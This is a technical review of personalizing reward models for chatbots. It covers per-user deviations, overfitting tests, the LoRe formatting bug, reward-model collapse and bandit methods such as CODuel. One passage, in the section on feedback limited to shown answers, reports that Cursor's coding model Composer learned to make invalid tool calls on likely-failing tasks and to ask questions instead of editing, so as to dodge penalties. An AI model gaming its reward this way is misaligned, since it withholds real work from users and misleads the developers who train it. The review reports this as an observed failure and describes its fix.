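Some of the comparisons favoured the proposed methods. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which their simulated users agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than guess. Li and colleagues' method gives newcomers only the common component, so PAL's large lead over it mainly shows the value of asking each newcomer for ten judgements. In the comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the simulated users cared about properties such as the number of adverbs. Both models date from 2024, and current models might do much better when shown the same examples.

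LoRe's result on PRISM is surprisingly good for four judgements per person. Its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a data-processing bug had affected LoRe's published accuracies.

PReF's test with volunteers provides more direct evidence, although its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 57% to 77%. The volunteers compared answers personalized for them with GPT-4o's usual answers, but not with answers personalized for somebody else, so some of the improvement could come from changes that most people would have liked.

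Lee and colleagues reran several methods with the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse setting (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
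| Variational reward factorization | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

In this comparison, the pooled model beat the three older methods on simulated users and roughly matched PAL and LoRe on real users. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by simulated users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new simulated users. Variational reward factorization beat the pooled model by 4.6 percentage points on simulated users, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points on the two groups of real people.

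Using a larger pooled model may help more than this. Raj trained pooled reward models on PRISM and found that one with 7 billion parameters was about three points more accurate than one with 0.5 billion. The larger model reached 64.0% on people outside the training data, though Raj split the participants differently from Lee and colleagues.

### Where to store the individual part

Individual weights in a reward model only score responses. To use them, a system can generate several responses and show the user the highest-scoring one, as Barreto and colleagues did with up to 40 candidates. A developer can also put the individual part into the language model or its prompt. The sizes below assume a language model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each.

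| Form | What the system keeps for each user | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Short code | Weights on shared directions | 8 numbers, or 16 bytes |
| Learned prefix | Vectors placed before the prompt as if they were extra words | 10 vectors, or 82 kilobytes |
| Private adapter | A set of small changes to the model's own weights | 4.19 million numbers, or 8.4 megabytes |
| Text | A description of the user or examples from their history | A few kilobytes, plus room in every prompt |

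Li and colleagues represent each user with a learned prefix, while *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses text. Users can read and correct text, but they may not describe their own tastes well. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, whereas PReF's answers won 76.7% of the time after five judgements and 80.2% after ten. But a language model decided which answers won, and PReF had learned from language models' judgements, so the comparison may have favoured PReF.

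A private adapter, most commonly a Lora, has the most room for individual differences, but much of it may duplicate other users' adapters. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (October 2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues trained separate adapters for many users and found the 32 directions that best summarized one group's adapters. These directions, under 1% of the number available, accounted for 54–68% of the squared size of other users' adapters. Directions from randomly regrouped data accounted for 14–21 percentage points less, which is still a substantial share, so some of the overlap probably comes from training all the adapters on the same task. Size also doesn't measure usefulness, so what matters most to a user could be in the remainder.

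They also measured whether strengthening a direction would improve a user's answers. This depended partly on the user, but differences between one user's own requests accounted for 83% of the variation in tagging films and 61% in sorting news articles. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable differences between people in their survey were specific to the question.

Sui and colleagues therefore built LINEUP, which stores 32 small adapters that all users share. It selects candidate adapters based on the user's history, chooses four of them based on the current request, and then makes a final correction using an eight-number code for that user. They compared LINEUP with other ways of storing what is specific to each user, using records of real people's past activity rather than judgements of chatbot answers.

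| Method | Film tags (accuracy) | News categories (accuracy) | Ratings (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| Retrieved history in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| Adapter generated from the user's history | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

For 1,024 users, LINEUP would need 151 megabytes in total, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters. LINEUP adds a 16-byte code for each user, but this doesn't include the user's history, which it needs to choose among the shared adapters. That choice matters much more than the code. Accuracy on film tags fell only from 64.5% to 63.4% without any individual correction, but it fell to 49.7% when the candidates were random. A short code can therefore be enough if the system also has a good record of the user's past behaviour.

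### Choosing by the amount of data per user

The shrinkage rule gives a rough estimate of how many directions a user's feedback can support. Suppose users' deviations have a variance of 0.25 on each direction, and each pair of responses differs by one unit on one direction only. A choice between evenly matched responses has a noise variance of about 4, so a user's own data get half the weight on a direction after about 16 choices. If a user spreads N choices evenly over d directions, their own data get a weight of about N/(N + 16d) on each.

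| Judgements per user | One direction | Two directions | Eight directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 16 | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 64 | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| 256 | 94% | 89% | 67% |

With four judgements and eight directions, a user's own data would get only 3% of the weight, which may help explain why personalization adds so little on PRISM. Better pairs would make each judgement more useful. Four judgements between responses that differ by two units provide about as much information as 16 between responses that differ by one, provided the outcome is still hard to predict.

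For a user who has given no feedback, the system should use the population term. If it knows which group the user belongs to, it could use that group's weights. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) learns the directions from everyone and the weights from each group, so a small group benefits from everyone else's data. But a user's demographic group may be a poor predictor of their individual tastes.

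When a user has given no more than about ten judgements, the safest option is to use one or two directions and choose the questions carefully. An encoder that has learned from many earlier users may also help at this stage. On PRISM, variational reward factorization beat PAL, the next best method, by the widest margin (1.9 percentage points) when only a single judgement was available. Encoders are also fast. Lee and colleagues' method calculates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit the weights take 83–114 milliseconds. For a million users, that is ten minutes instead of about a day or more.

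With roughly ten to a hundred judgements from each user, a developer can fit each user's signed deviations on a few directions. With 40 judgements per user, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six directions on their expanded version of PRISM.

Private adapters need much more information than a few clicks supply. They make more sense for users with a long written history, since a paragraph someone wrote reveals more about their style than a choice between two responses. Even for these users, the system can keep the population term and shrink the adapter's changes towards zero, so that the answers a user receives move away from everyone else's only as their history grows.

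## Testing whether the individual part is real or overfitted

Giving each user a deviation from the shared preferences lets a reward model fit past feedback more closely even if all users want the same thing. Suppose a user chooses between ten pairs of responses by flipping a coin. A model with eight adjustable weights for that user can reproduce all ten choices 98% of the time, but it will get only about half of the next ten right. This is called overfitting to a rater, because the weights fit chance patterns in one person's past feedback that don't predict later choices. So a high score on the training data isn't evidence that the individual part is real.

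### The test procedure

The developer should first set aside test data that shares no text with the training data. In Community Alignment, each choice of one response from four produces three pairs with the same winner. If a developer holds out 20% of pairs at random, 96% of the test pairs will have a winner that also wins in the training data, so a model can do well by remembering winners. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole conversation turns. If many users judge the same responses, the developer should hold out whole prompts for all users. Testing on a later session also helps to exclude preferences that reflect a passing mood.

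The next step is to predict each user's held-out choices three times: with their own reward, with the reward of another randomly chosen user, and with one reward fitted to the whole population. If the population's reward predicts 66% of choices correctly, the other two scores could mean several things.

| Own reward | Another user's reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 60% | Users differ, and the model has learned how |
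| 64% | 60% | Users differ, but the estimates are too noisy to use |
| 66% | 66% | The deviations have almost no effect |
| 60% | 60% | The deviations are fitting noise |

In the second row, a user's own reward beats another user's, but the population's reward beats both, so the developer would do better to use that.

The developer then sets all the deviations in the fitted model to zero and measures accuracy again. The change in accuracy shows how much the deviations add to a population term that the model learned alongside them.

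If the individual parts of the model add nothing, users may not differ, or the method may be unable to detect their differences. To find out, the developer adds a known preference to the data, for example by relabelling some users' choices as if they liked brevity, and checks whether the method recovers it. As the opposite check, the developer scrambles the real choices at random, which should reduce accuracy to 50%. When Eldagla and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment.

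### Reward Basis Decomposition on real and planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues used this procedure to test Reward Basis Decomposition, their method of splitting each user's weights into a population term and a deviation. They took response embeddings from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they left unchanged. They sampled 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and used 1,029 people from PRISM, with far less data per person.

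On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and the new method 67.0%. Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from the population term. On both datasets, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than another user's did.

The penalty that shrinks the deviations could have hidden real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths, including no penalty. None of them made the deviations useful. Restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 pairs didn't help either.

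They also tested the model on new users. They fitted the directions and the population term to 140 users, froze both, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Population term only | With the user's deviation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
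| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The ranges show variation over three random seeds. The loss with five pairs is within this variation, so it may be due to chance, but adaptation didn't help at any size.

The method did find preferences that the researchers had planted. They created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities, such as confidence, and had them all judge the same responses. On one split of the data, a user's own reward predicted 91% of their held-out choices, compared with 58% for another user's reward and 52% for the population's. Even in this test, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted tastes rather than to another user's.

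In a second test, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM itself. They removed any preference participants had along one direction in the embeddings, then made one group favour that direction and another group oppose it. With 15 pairs per user, the method's accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. So 15 pairs can be enough to learn a strong preference.

### What the null result does and doesn't show

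The result is good evidence that these deviations aren't worth using on these two datasets with these embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it is much weaker evidence that people have no individual preferences.

One reason is that moderate differences in taste have little effect on accuracy. Suppose the population term typically favors one response over another by about 1 point, each user's taste typically changes that lead by 0.5, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The population term alone would then correctly predict about 66% of choices, much as it did on Community Alignment. Knowing every user's taste exactly would raise this only to about 68.5%, because most of the errors come from randomness in the choices. If the estimated deviations captured a third of the variation in taste, accuracy would be about 67%. A test could easily miss a gain that small, especially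 with 200 users.

The planted preferences were much easier to find because they were perfectly consistent and, in PRISM, split people into two opposed groups. Planting weaker and noisier preferences would show how small a difference the method can detect.

The embeddings may also leave out what distinguishes one user from another, because they come from a reward model trained on pooled choices. Barreto and colleagues tried to personalize this kind of model by refitting its last layer, and failed. The planted preferences couldn't reveal whether the embeddings lack this information, because Eldagla and colleagues defined those preferences using the embeddings.

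Raj's improved predictions of PRISM participants' scores don't contradict the null result. When Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that they carried no information about the responses, most of the gain remained. The improvement therefore came mainly from learning that some people give higher ratings than others, which doesn't help predict their choices.

### The formatting error in LoRe's code

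Holding out data doesn't help if the test data contain the same flaw as the training data. LoRe gives each user non-negative weights on shared directions. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released for LoRe, the model predicted about 98% of held-out choices.

The code had stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list in the programming language Python. The rejected responses therefore reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and the model could pick the winner by looking for the one without them. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. (It is unclear how much the error affected the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published for PRISM.)

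The test procedure would have exposed this, because every direction the model learned had converged on the formatting difference, so one user's reward would have worked as well as another's. The 98% accuracy was also suspiciously high. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were so inconsistent that even a perfect model of their tastes would predict only about 80% of their choices. Accuracy far above that level probably comes from a flaw in the data.

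LoRe still overfitted with the formatting corrected. On Community Alignment, it reproduced 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of held-out ones. Reward Basis Decomposition reproduced 72.5% of the training choices and predicted 67% of held-out ones. With only one direction, LoRe could memorize little and nearly matched the existing reward model.

Other shortcuts are harder to spot than stray brackets. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of users. They measured how much more confidently it predicted a choice when that choice was in the training data than when it wasn't. On PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, this gap depended most on which model had written each response. The reward model had learned to favour certain models' writing and memorized the cases where people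 disagreed.

In the Community Alignment dataset, the gap was unusually large for people with at most a secondary education. They didn't differ from other participants in their English or topics, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. If a personalized model's code for a user mainly records when they were recruited, it may improve accuracy on this dataset but be useless in a product.

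### When individual reward models collapse

Average accuracy can hide that a method fails badly for some users. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, studied this with systems that write several candidate answers and let a reward model pick the best. The tasks included writing headlines, product reviews and academic paper titles in a particular person's style. They measured quality by how closely a candidate's wording matched what that person had written.

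One study compared a pooled reward model with a separate model for each user and calculated two correlations between the models' scores and true quality. The per-user correlation covers all of one user's candidates. A value below 0.1 means the model has collapsed and gives nearly the same score to everything. The per-query correlation covers the candidates for a single request. If it is negative, the model tends to prefer the worse candidates.

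For product reviews, the individual models had a slightly higher average per-user correlation than the pooled model (0.43 against 0.40). But they chose worse reviews, because they had collapsed for five users in a test of only 20. The pooled model hadn't collapsed for anyone. For academic titles, per-query correlations were negative for 37% of requests with the individual models and 46% with the pooled model. The pooled model did no better than picking titles at random.

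Zhang and He combine these failures in a formula for the expected quality of the chosen answer:

quality ≈ average quality + (1 − α) × [(1 − β) × r₊ − β × r₋] × s × √(ln N)

Here α is the share of users whose model has collapsed and β is the share of the remaining requests with a negative correlation. The average strength of the correlation is r₊ where it is positive and r₋ where it is negative. N is the number of candidates, and s reflects how much they vary in quality. The benefit grows with the square root of the logarithm of N, so going from 5 candidates to 30 increases it by only about 45%. The product of the first two brackets is the effective correlation, which determines how much of that benefit the reward model obtains.

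For the individual models of product reviews, the calculation is

(1 − 0.25) × (0.81 × 0.324 − 0.19 × 0.254) = 0.16

| Reward model for product reviews | Users with collapse | Requests with negative correlation | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Individual | 25% | 19% | 0.16 |
| Individual with learned variance | 0% | 0% | 0.76 |

Across all five tasks and three kinds of reward model, the formula's predictions were off by about 3% on average. Zhang and He had to measure the correlations first, so the formula mostly explains failures instead of forecasting them.

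Collapse tends to happen when a user's candidates are all about equally good. For product reviews, it affected 30% of users in the half with the least varied scores and 10% of the others. A model trained in the usual way can keep its errors small for such users by always predicting the average.

The fix is to train the model to predict a variance along with each score, by minimizing

½ × ln(variance) + (true score − predicted score)² / (2 × variance)

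Raising the predicted variance reduces the penalty for an error, and the logarithm stops the model from raising it for everything. The variance also controls how strongly each example changes the predicted score. If the variance quadruples, the same error has a quarter of the effect. Examples that the model can't fit therefore distort its other predictions less. Averaged over the five tasks, the share of users with collapsed models fell from 15% to zero, and the share of requests with negative correlations fell from 25% to 6%.

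Making the individual models smaller didn't prevent collapse, which suggests that the collapse isn't ordinary overfitting. The learned variance wasn't a useful warning when choosing an answer either, since selecting by predicted score alone worked at least as well as any rule that also used the variance.

Zhang and He didn't compare their individual models with a pooled model that also learned a variance, so some of the improvement may come from the better training method rather than from personalization. Scoring candidates with another user's model would help separate the two effects. Their users also had long histories, and every past text provided many scored candidates. A chatbot's developer usually has much less data about each user.

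### Evidence that individual preferences can help

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets and found large benefits where users disagreed most.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority | Benefit from personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 98% | 51–59% | Largest |
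| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 16% | 33–93% | Substantial |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 27% | 81–87% | Little |

P-SOUPS simulates users with opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. When users disagreed strongly, methods differed by up to 36%. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. Li and colleagues' method, which adds a personal offset to a common component, improved on it by up to 6%.

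One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's preferences poorly and a separate model predicted them well. Li and colleagues' method was only partly successful for this user, although it had the best average accuracy. Developers should therefore check accuracy for each user, because the average can improve while predictions get worse for the most unusual users.

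Personalization can also harm a reward model's general performance. Dong and colleagues took a model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it to individual users, and tested it on a general benchmark. Its performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the two simulated datasets, but hardly changed after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries. A simulated user who prefers a friendly style hasn't asked for unsafe answers, so the drop is probably a side effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on choices pooled across users would show how much of the drop comes from personalization.

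*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the answer that followed the list at most 75.9% of the time when it had no information about the user, and 98–99% of the time when it was given the list.

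The model had no information about the user, so the 75.9% doesn't measure personalization. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between what individuals want and what most people want. A small difference in general quality may also have contributed, since human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

The gap between 76% and 98% shows that knowing what someone wants from an answer is valuable, but not that a system can work this out from the person's past behaviour. Adding users' past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. When another model first turned that history into a list of likely requirements, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't distinguish a lasting preference from what the user needed on that occasion.

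In the most direct test, people judge a model trained on their own feedback. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: one fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM feedback, one that also used the participant's own feedback, an ordinary model, and one whose prompt described the participant.

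| Model | Chosen as the best first response | Rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with the participant's own feedback | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled feedback. Using the participant's own feedback added about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant for ratings but not for people's final rankings. Feedback from 2023 still had some effect in 2025, which is encouraging. But the experiment didn't give participants a model personalized for somebody else, so some of the 1.5 points could come from the different training method.

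Other recent gains are also modest. *SynthesizeMe*, which describes each user in text, reports a significant improvement on PRISM and Chatbot Arena for language models used as judges, but only a slight one for trained reward models. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.3% on personalized benchmarks, and gained about 3% more when it combined several scoring schemes for each user and drew on similar users.

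### Why the results disagree

Simulated users probably explain much of the difference in size. They never contradict themselves unless programmed to, so a method can learn their tastes from fewer choices and predict their choices almost perfectly. Kirk and colleagues tested simulation by having GPT-4o play each returning participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost exactly but was wrong about most individuals' favourites. When it read a participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

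Simulation can't be the whole explanation, because the benefit also varied between Dong and colleagues' two simulated datasets. They argue that the room for personalization is the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and users' consistency with themselves. This fits their results better than a count of disagreements. The real raters of Reddit summaries disagreed with each other more often than the PersonalLLM users, but each usually agreed with the majority, and some of the disagreement may have come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. PersonalLLM had one user who consistently wanted something different from the others, and no pooled model could serve that user well.

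More data per user helps only if there is something consistent to learn. In Zhang and He's main task, using all of a user's history instead of a tenth raised the correlation with true quality from 0.67 to 0.92. But Dong and colleagues found little benefit despite having a lot of data from each of their five Reddit raters. On Community Alignment, even the users with the most pairs showed no benefit.

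Personalization may have helped more in Zhang and He's study than on PRISM because users' writing reveals more about them than their choices do. This is more likely than the explanation that style is personal while values are shared, for which the evidence is weak. Zhang and He studied writing style, and PRISM sought out values and controversies, but judging Reddit summaries is also largely a matter of style, and personalization hardly helped there. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, report strong personalization from a single example, but their examples include the response the user wanted, not just a choice between two.

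Individual preferences therefore seem to be real, but for typical chatbot users they are small compared with the noise in a few dozen choices. Modeling them will probably bring a large benefit only for users who consistently disagree with the majority or have supplied a lot of their own writing.

### Symptoms of overfitting and their remedies

Stronger shrinkage helps if a model has memorized a user's choices, but it can't fix a formatting error, and it would make a collapsed model's scores even more alike. So the table includes some problems that resemble overfitting but need different remedies.

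| Symptom | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much higher on training choices than on held-out ones | LoRe on Community Alignment: 99.5% and 61% | Use fewer directions and shrink deviations more strongly |
| Accuracy is much higher for users in the training data than for new users | VPL, according to Bose and colleagues | Choose settings using people the model has never seen |
| A user's own reward predicts no better than another user's | PRISM and Community Alignment | Use only the population term |
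| The first few examples reduce accuracy | Five or ten pairs from a newcomer | Shrink more at first, and wait for more feedback |
| The model predicts people better than they predict themselves | LoRe's 98% | Look for differences in formatting and for text shared with the training data |
| Predictions depend on who wrote the response or how the user was recruited | PRISM and Community Alignment, according to Verhoeven and colleagues | Compare responses from the same model, and test on users recruited differently |
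| Nearly all of a user's responses get the same score | Five of 20 product reviewers | Learn a variance, or return to the pooled model for that user |
| Safety or reasoning gets worse | Dong and colleagues' simulated users | Keep those scores common to everyone, and retest after each update |

Trying many remedies on the same test data can also cause overfitting, because one of them will eventually look good by luck. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random starting point changed accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while the settings they were comparing differed in accuracy by about 0.1 points. So they started every run from the same point, chose the settings on separate validation data, and used the test data only for the final measurement.

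## Updating both parts while users are being served

The tests in the last section used judgements collected in advance. A system that learns while it serves users has to collect its own, and it gets feedback only on the answers it shows. Users also arrive one after another, so the system has to answer the first before it has any estimate of what people in general want.

### Feedback covers only what the system showed

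Suppose a user likes 60% of a chatbot's long answers and 70% of its short ones. The chatbot tries each style once, then always uses the style with the higher share of liked answers so far. There is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the user likes the first long answer and dislikes the first short one. The share for short answers then stays at zero and the share for long answers stays above zero, so the chatbot never gives this user a short answer again. Over 1,000 answers, the user likes about 100 fewer than if the chatbot had always given short ones.

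Personalization also distorts the estimate of the shared preference. Suppose half of users would give short answers 4.5 stars and the other half 3.0, for a true average of 3.75. A system that has roughly learned which group each user belongs to shows short answers to the first group 90% of the time and to the second group 20% of the time. The ratings it collects for short answers then average 4.23, because most of them come from people who like short answers. As the system gets better at serving individuals, it overestimates the popularity of every style by more.

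The developer can correct this by dividing each rating's weight by the probability that the system would show that answer to that user. Ratings from the second group then count 4.5 times as much as ratings from the first, and the average returns to 3.75. The correction requires a record of those probabilities, and it fails if any of them is zero.

A model can also learn to avoid feedback. Cursor originally excluded training examples in which its coding model, Composer, made an invalid tool call (a badly formed command to read a file or run a program). According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid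 calls as failures. It noticed the second when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward.

### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

Statisticians call this kind of learning a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines learns only about the ones they play, so they must sometimes give up a likely win to find out whether another machine pays better.

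The usual measure of performance is regret, the total gap in value between the best available option and each option the system chose. If a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, both answers count toward regret. Suppose a user would value three possible answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Showing the second and third gives a regret of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Showing the best two gives a regret of 0.1. Even a perfectly informed system would have that much regret, because it has to show two different answers. Excess regret is any regret above that minimum.

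Thompson sampling is a common way to decide when to explore. The system draws one possible value at random from its current belief about the user and acts as if it were true. Suppose it estimates a user's weight on brevity at 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It will draw a positive value, and so give a short answer, about 66% of the time. Once feedback has reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, it will give short answers 98% of the time.

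Another method adds randomness directly to the choice. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses it to personalize summaries of product reviews. The system scores each review sentence by how well it fits the user's interests, then picks sentences with probability proportional to e^(β × score). If two sentences score 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the higher-scoring one 55% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 10. β rises as the user gives more feedback. When a user rates a summary above their own usual rating, the system raises their weights on the aspects the summary emphasized, such as durability. It lowers those weights after a below-average rating. These updates affect only that user and leave the language model unchanged. Roy and colleagues tested this learning process with simulated feedback.

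### Fast updates for the user, slow updates for the population

The user's next question may arrive within seconds, so the system should update its estimate of that user after every choice. It can update the population prior more slowly, for example after each session. All the choices in a session come from one person, so together they provide only one example of how people differ. Keeping the prior fixed during the session also avoids counting the same choices twice, once in the prior and again in the estimate of that user.

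Hierarchical Thompson sampling treats each user's preferences as a population mean plus an individual deviation, and learns the mean from earlier users. One version, Meta-TS, draws a possible population mean at the start of each session and keeps it until the end. Another, HierTS, draws a new one for every question, taking into account the current user's choices so far.

### How CODuel works

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (October 2026) introduces CODuel, which learns more about the population than just its mean. The setting is a maths tutor that can answer in six styles: rigorous proof, worked examples, leading questions, analogies, a short crib sheet or patient numbered steps. For each question, the system shows answers in two of these styles, and the student picks one.

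CODuel describes a student with seven numbers. Six are the student's general preferences, one for each style. The seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's scores for how well each style suits the question. CODuel corrects these scores using all completed sessions, so every student shares the same correction.

CODuel's prior describes the population as a mixture of clusters, each with its own average and spread. It also includes one very broad component for students unlike any it has seen. After *n* students, that component has a weight of at least 20 / (20 + n), which is 100% at the start, 50% after 20 students and 5% after 350. After each session, CODuel refits the clusters and adds a new one if the broad component fits a student better than any existing cluster does.

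During a session, CODuel updates its estimate of the student within every cluster after each choice, and gives more weight to the clusters that predicted the choice well. Suppose two clusters start with equal weight, and one gives an 80% chance that the student will pick the worked example while the other gives 30%. If the student picks it, the first cluster's weight rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%. If the student picks the worked example again and the predictions are the same, the weight rises to 88%.

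**Choosing a pair.** CODuel adds the regret it expects from showing a pair now to the regret it expects over the rest of the session, given what the student's choice would reveal. Suppose a safe pair has a regret of 0.2 and would lead to an average regret of 0.30 on each later question. A more informative pair has a regret of 0.5 but would reduce the later average to 0.25. With 23 questions left, the informative pair is better, with a total regret of 6.25 compared with 7.10. With three left, the safe pair is better, with a total of 1.10 compared with 1.25.

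CODuel uses a gate to decide whether the population prior chooses the pairs. It also runs a second learner that starts from scratch with each student. Both learners predict each choice before the student makes it. If the learner with the population prior gave the student's actual choice a 70% chance and the other gave it 60%, the first gains ln(0.7 / 0.6) = 0.15 points. CODuel adds up these points to get the first learner's lead for each student. Once at least eight students have finished, the gate is open only while the average lead per student is more than half its standard error. For example, if the lead averages 0.6 over 16 students with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.5, so the lead exceeds the threshold of 0.25 and the gate opens.

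This threshold is lenient. If the two learners were equally good, the gate would still be open about 31% of the time by chance.

### Results on TutorDuel

The same paper introduces TutorDuel, a benchmark in which a language model plays the students. One roster uses eight written profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline and a history student who learns by being asked questions. Two others, Composite and Quirky, each have 350 different students built from combinations of traits. Quirky also adds oddities, such as a dislike of numbered lists. On each roster, 350 students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. Every method starts with no data.

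The score is the percentage of excess regret that a method removes compared with showing random pairs.

| Method | What it learns from earlier students | Eight profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One set of weights for everyone | 17 | 31 | 33 |
| COLDB | Groups of similar students | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| HierTS | The population mean | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CoLSTIM | Nothing | 33 | 28 | 28 |
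| CODuel without transfer | Nothing | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CODuel | Clusters and their spread | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | – | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Learning from other students raised CODuel's score from 27–30 to 44–48. This transfer helped later arrivals more, reducing CODuel's excess regret by 14–16% for the first quarter of students and 27–31% for the last quarter. Scores also varied between the eight profiles, from 29 for a student retaking the course to 61 for the history student.

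These results show how well CODuel learns a simulated student's choices, not how satisfied real students would be or how much they would learn. To check the simulation, two of the researchers judged which answer the described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. The language model's choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. CODuel also came first on all three rosters when a different model simulated the students.

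### Why the population mean wasn't enough

HierTS did better than learning about each student separately on Composite and Quirky, but worse on the eight profiles, probably because those eight students had little in common. The table adds a fourth roster, which combined new questions with the profiles the researchers used during development.

| Roster | Variation common to all students | Variation between students | HierTS score | Score without transfer |
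|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development profiles, new questions | 20.5% | 28.2% | 43 | 29 |
| Composite | 13.1% | 30.4% | 37 | 27 |
| Quirky | 13.0% | 34.5% | 38 | 28 |
| Eight new profiles | 7.1% | 50.3% | 23 | 30 |

(Most of the remaining variation was in how a student's preferences changed from question to question.)

On the eight new profiles, differences between students were seven times as large as what they shared, so the mean was a poor estimate for any one student. The researchers had tuned HierTS on the development profiles, where the best setting assumed that students differ very little. This setting pulled the estimates for the new students strongly towards the mean. But even the best setting for the new profiles raised HierTS's score only to 24.

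Thompson sampling may explain some of the remaining gap. When the researchers used it to choose pairs in CODuel, keeping the same clusters, excess regret on the development roster rose by 22%. Whenever a random draw comes from the wrong cluster, the student sees two unsuitable answers, and a session of 24 questions leaves little time to make up for them. CODuel's look-ahead method wasn't clearly better than showing the two styles that seemed best. It reduced excess regret on the eight profiles, slightly increased it on Composite and made no clear difference on Quirky.

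Learning how students vary around the mean was much more important. Replacing the mixture with a single cluster that had almost no spread raised CODuel's excess regret by 30% on the eight profiles and by 9% and 12% on the other two rosters. A single cluster with a learned spread was 7% worse than the mixture on the eight profiles but about 2% better on the other two. The learned spread includes correlations between styles, so if students who like proofs tend to dislike analogies, one choice provides information about both. A developer could therefore start with one cluster and a learned spread, and add more clusters only if they improve predictions.

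### When users have nothing in common

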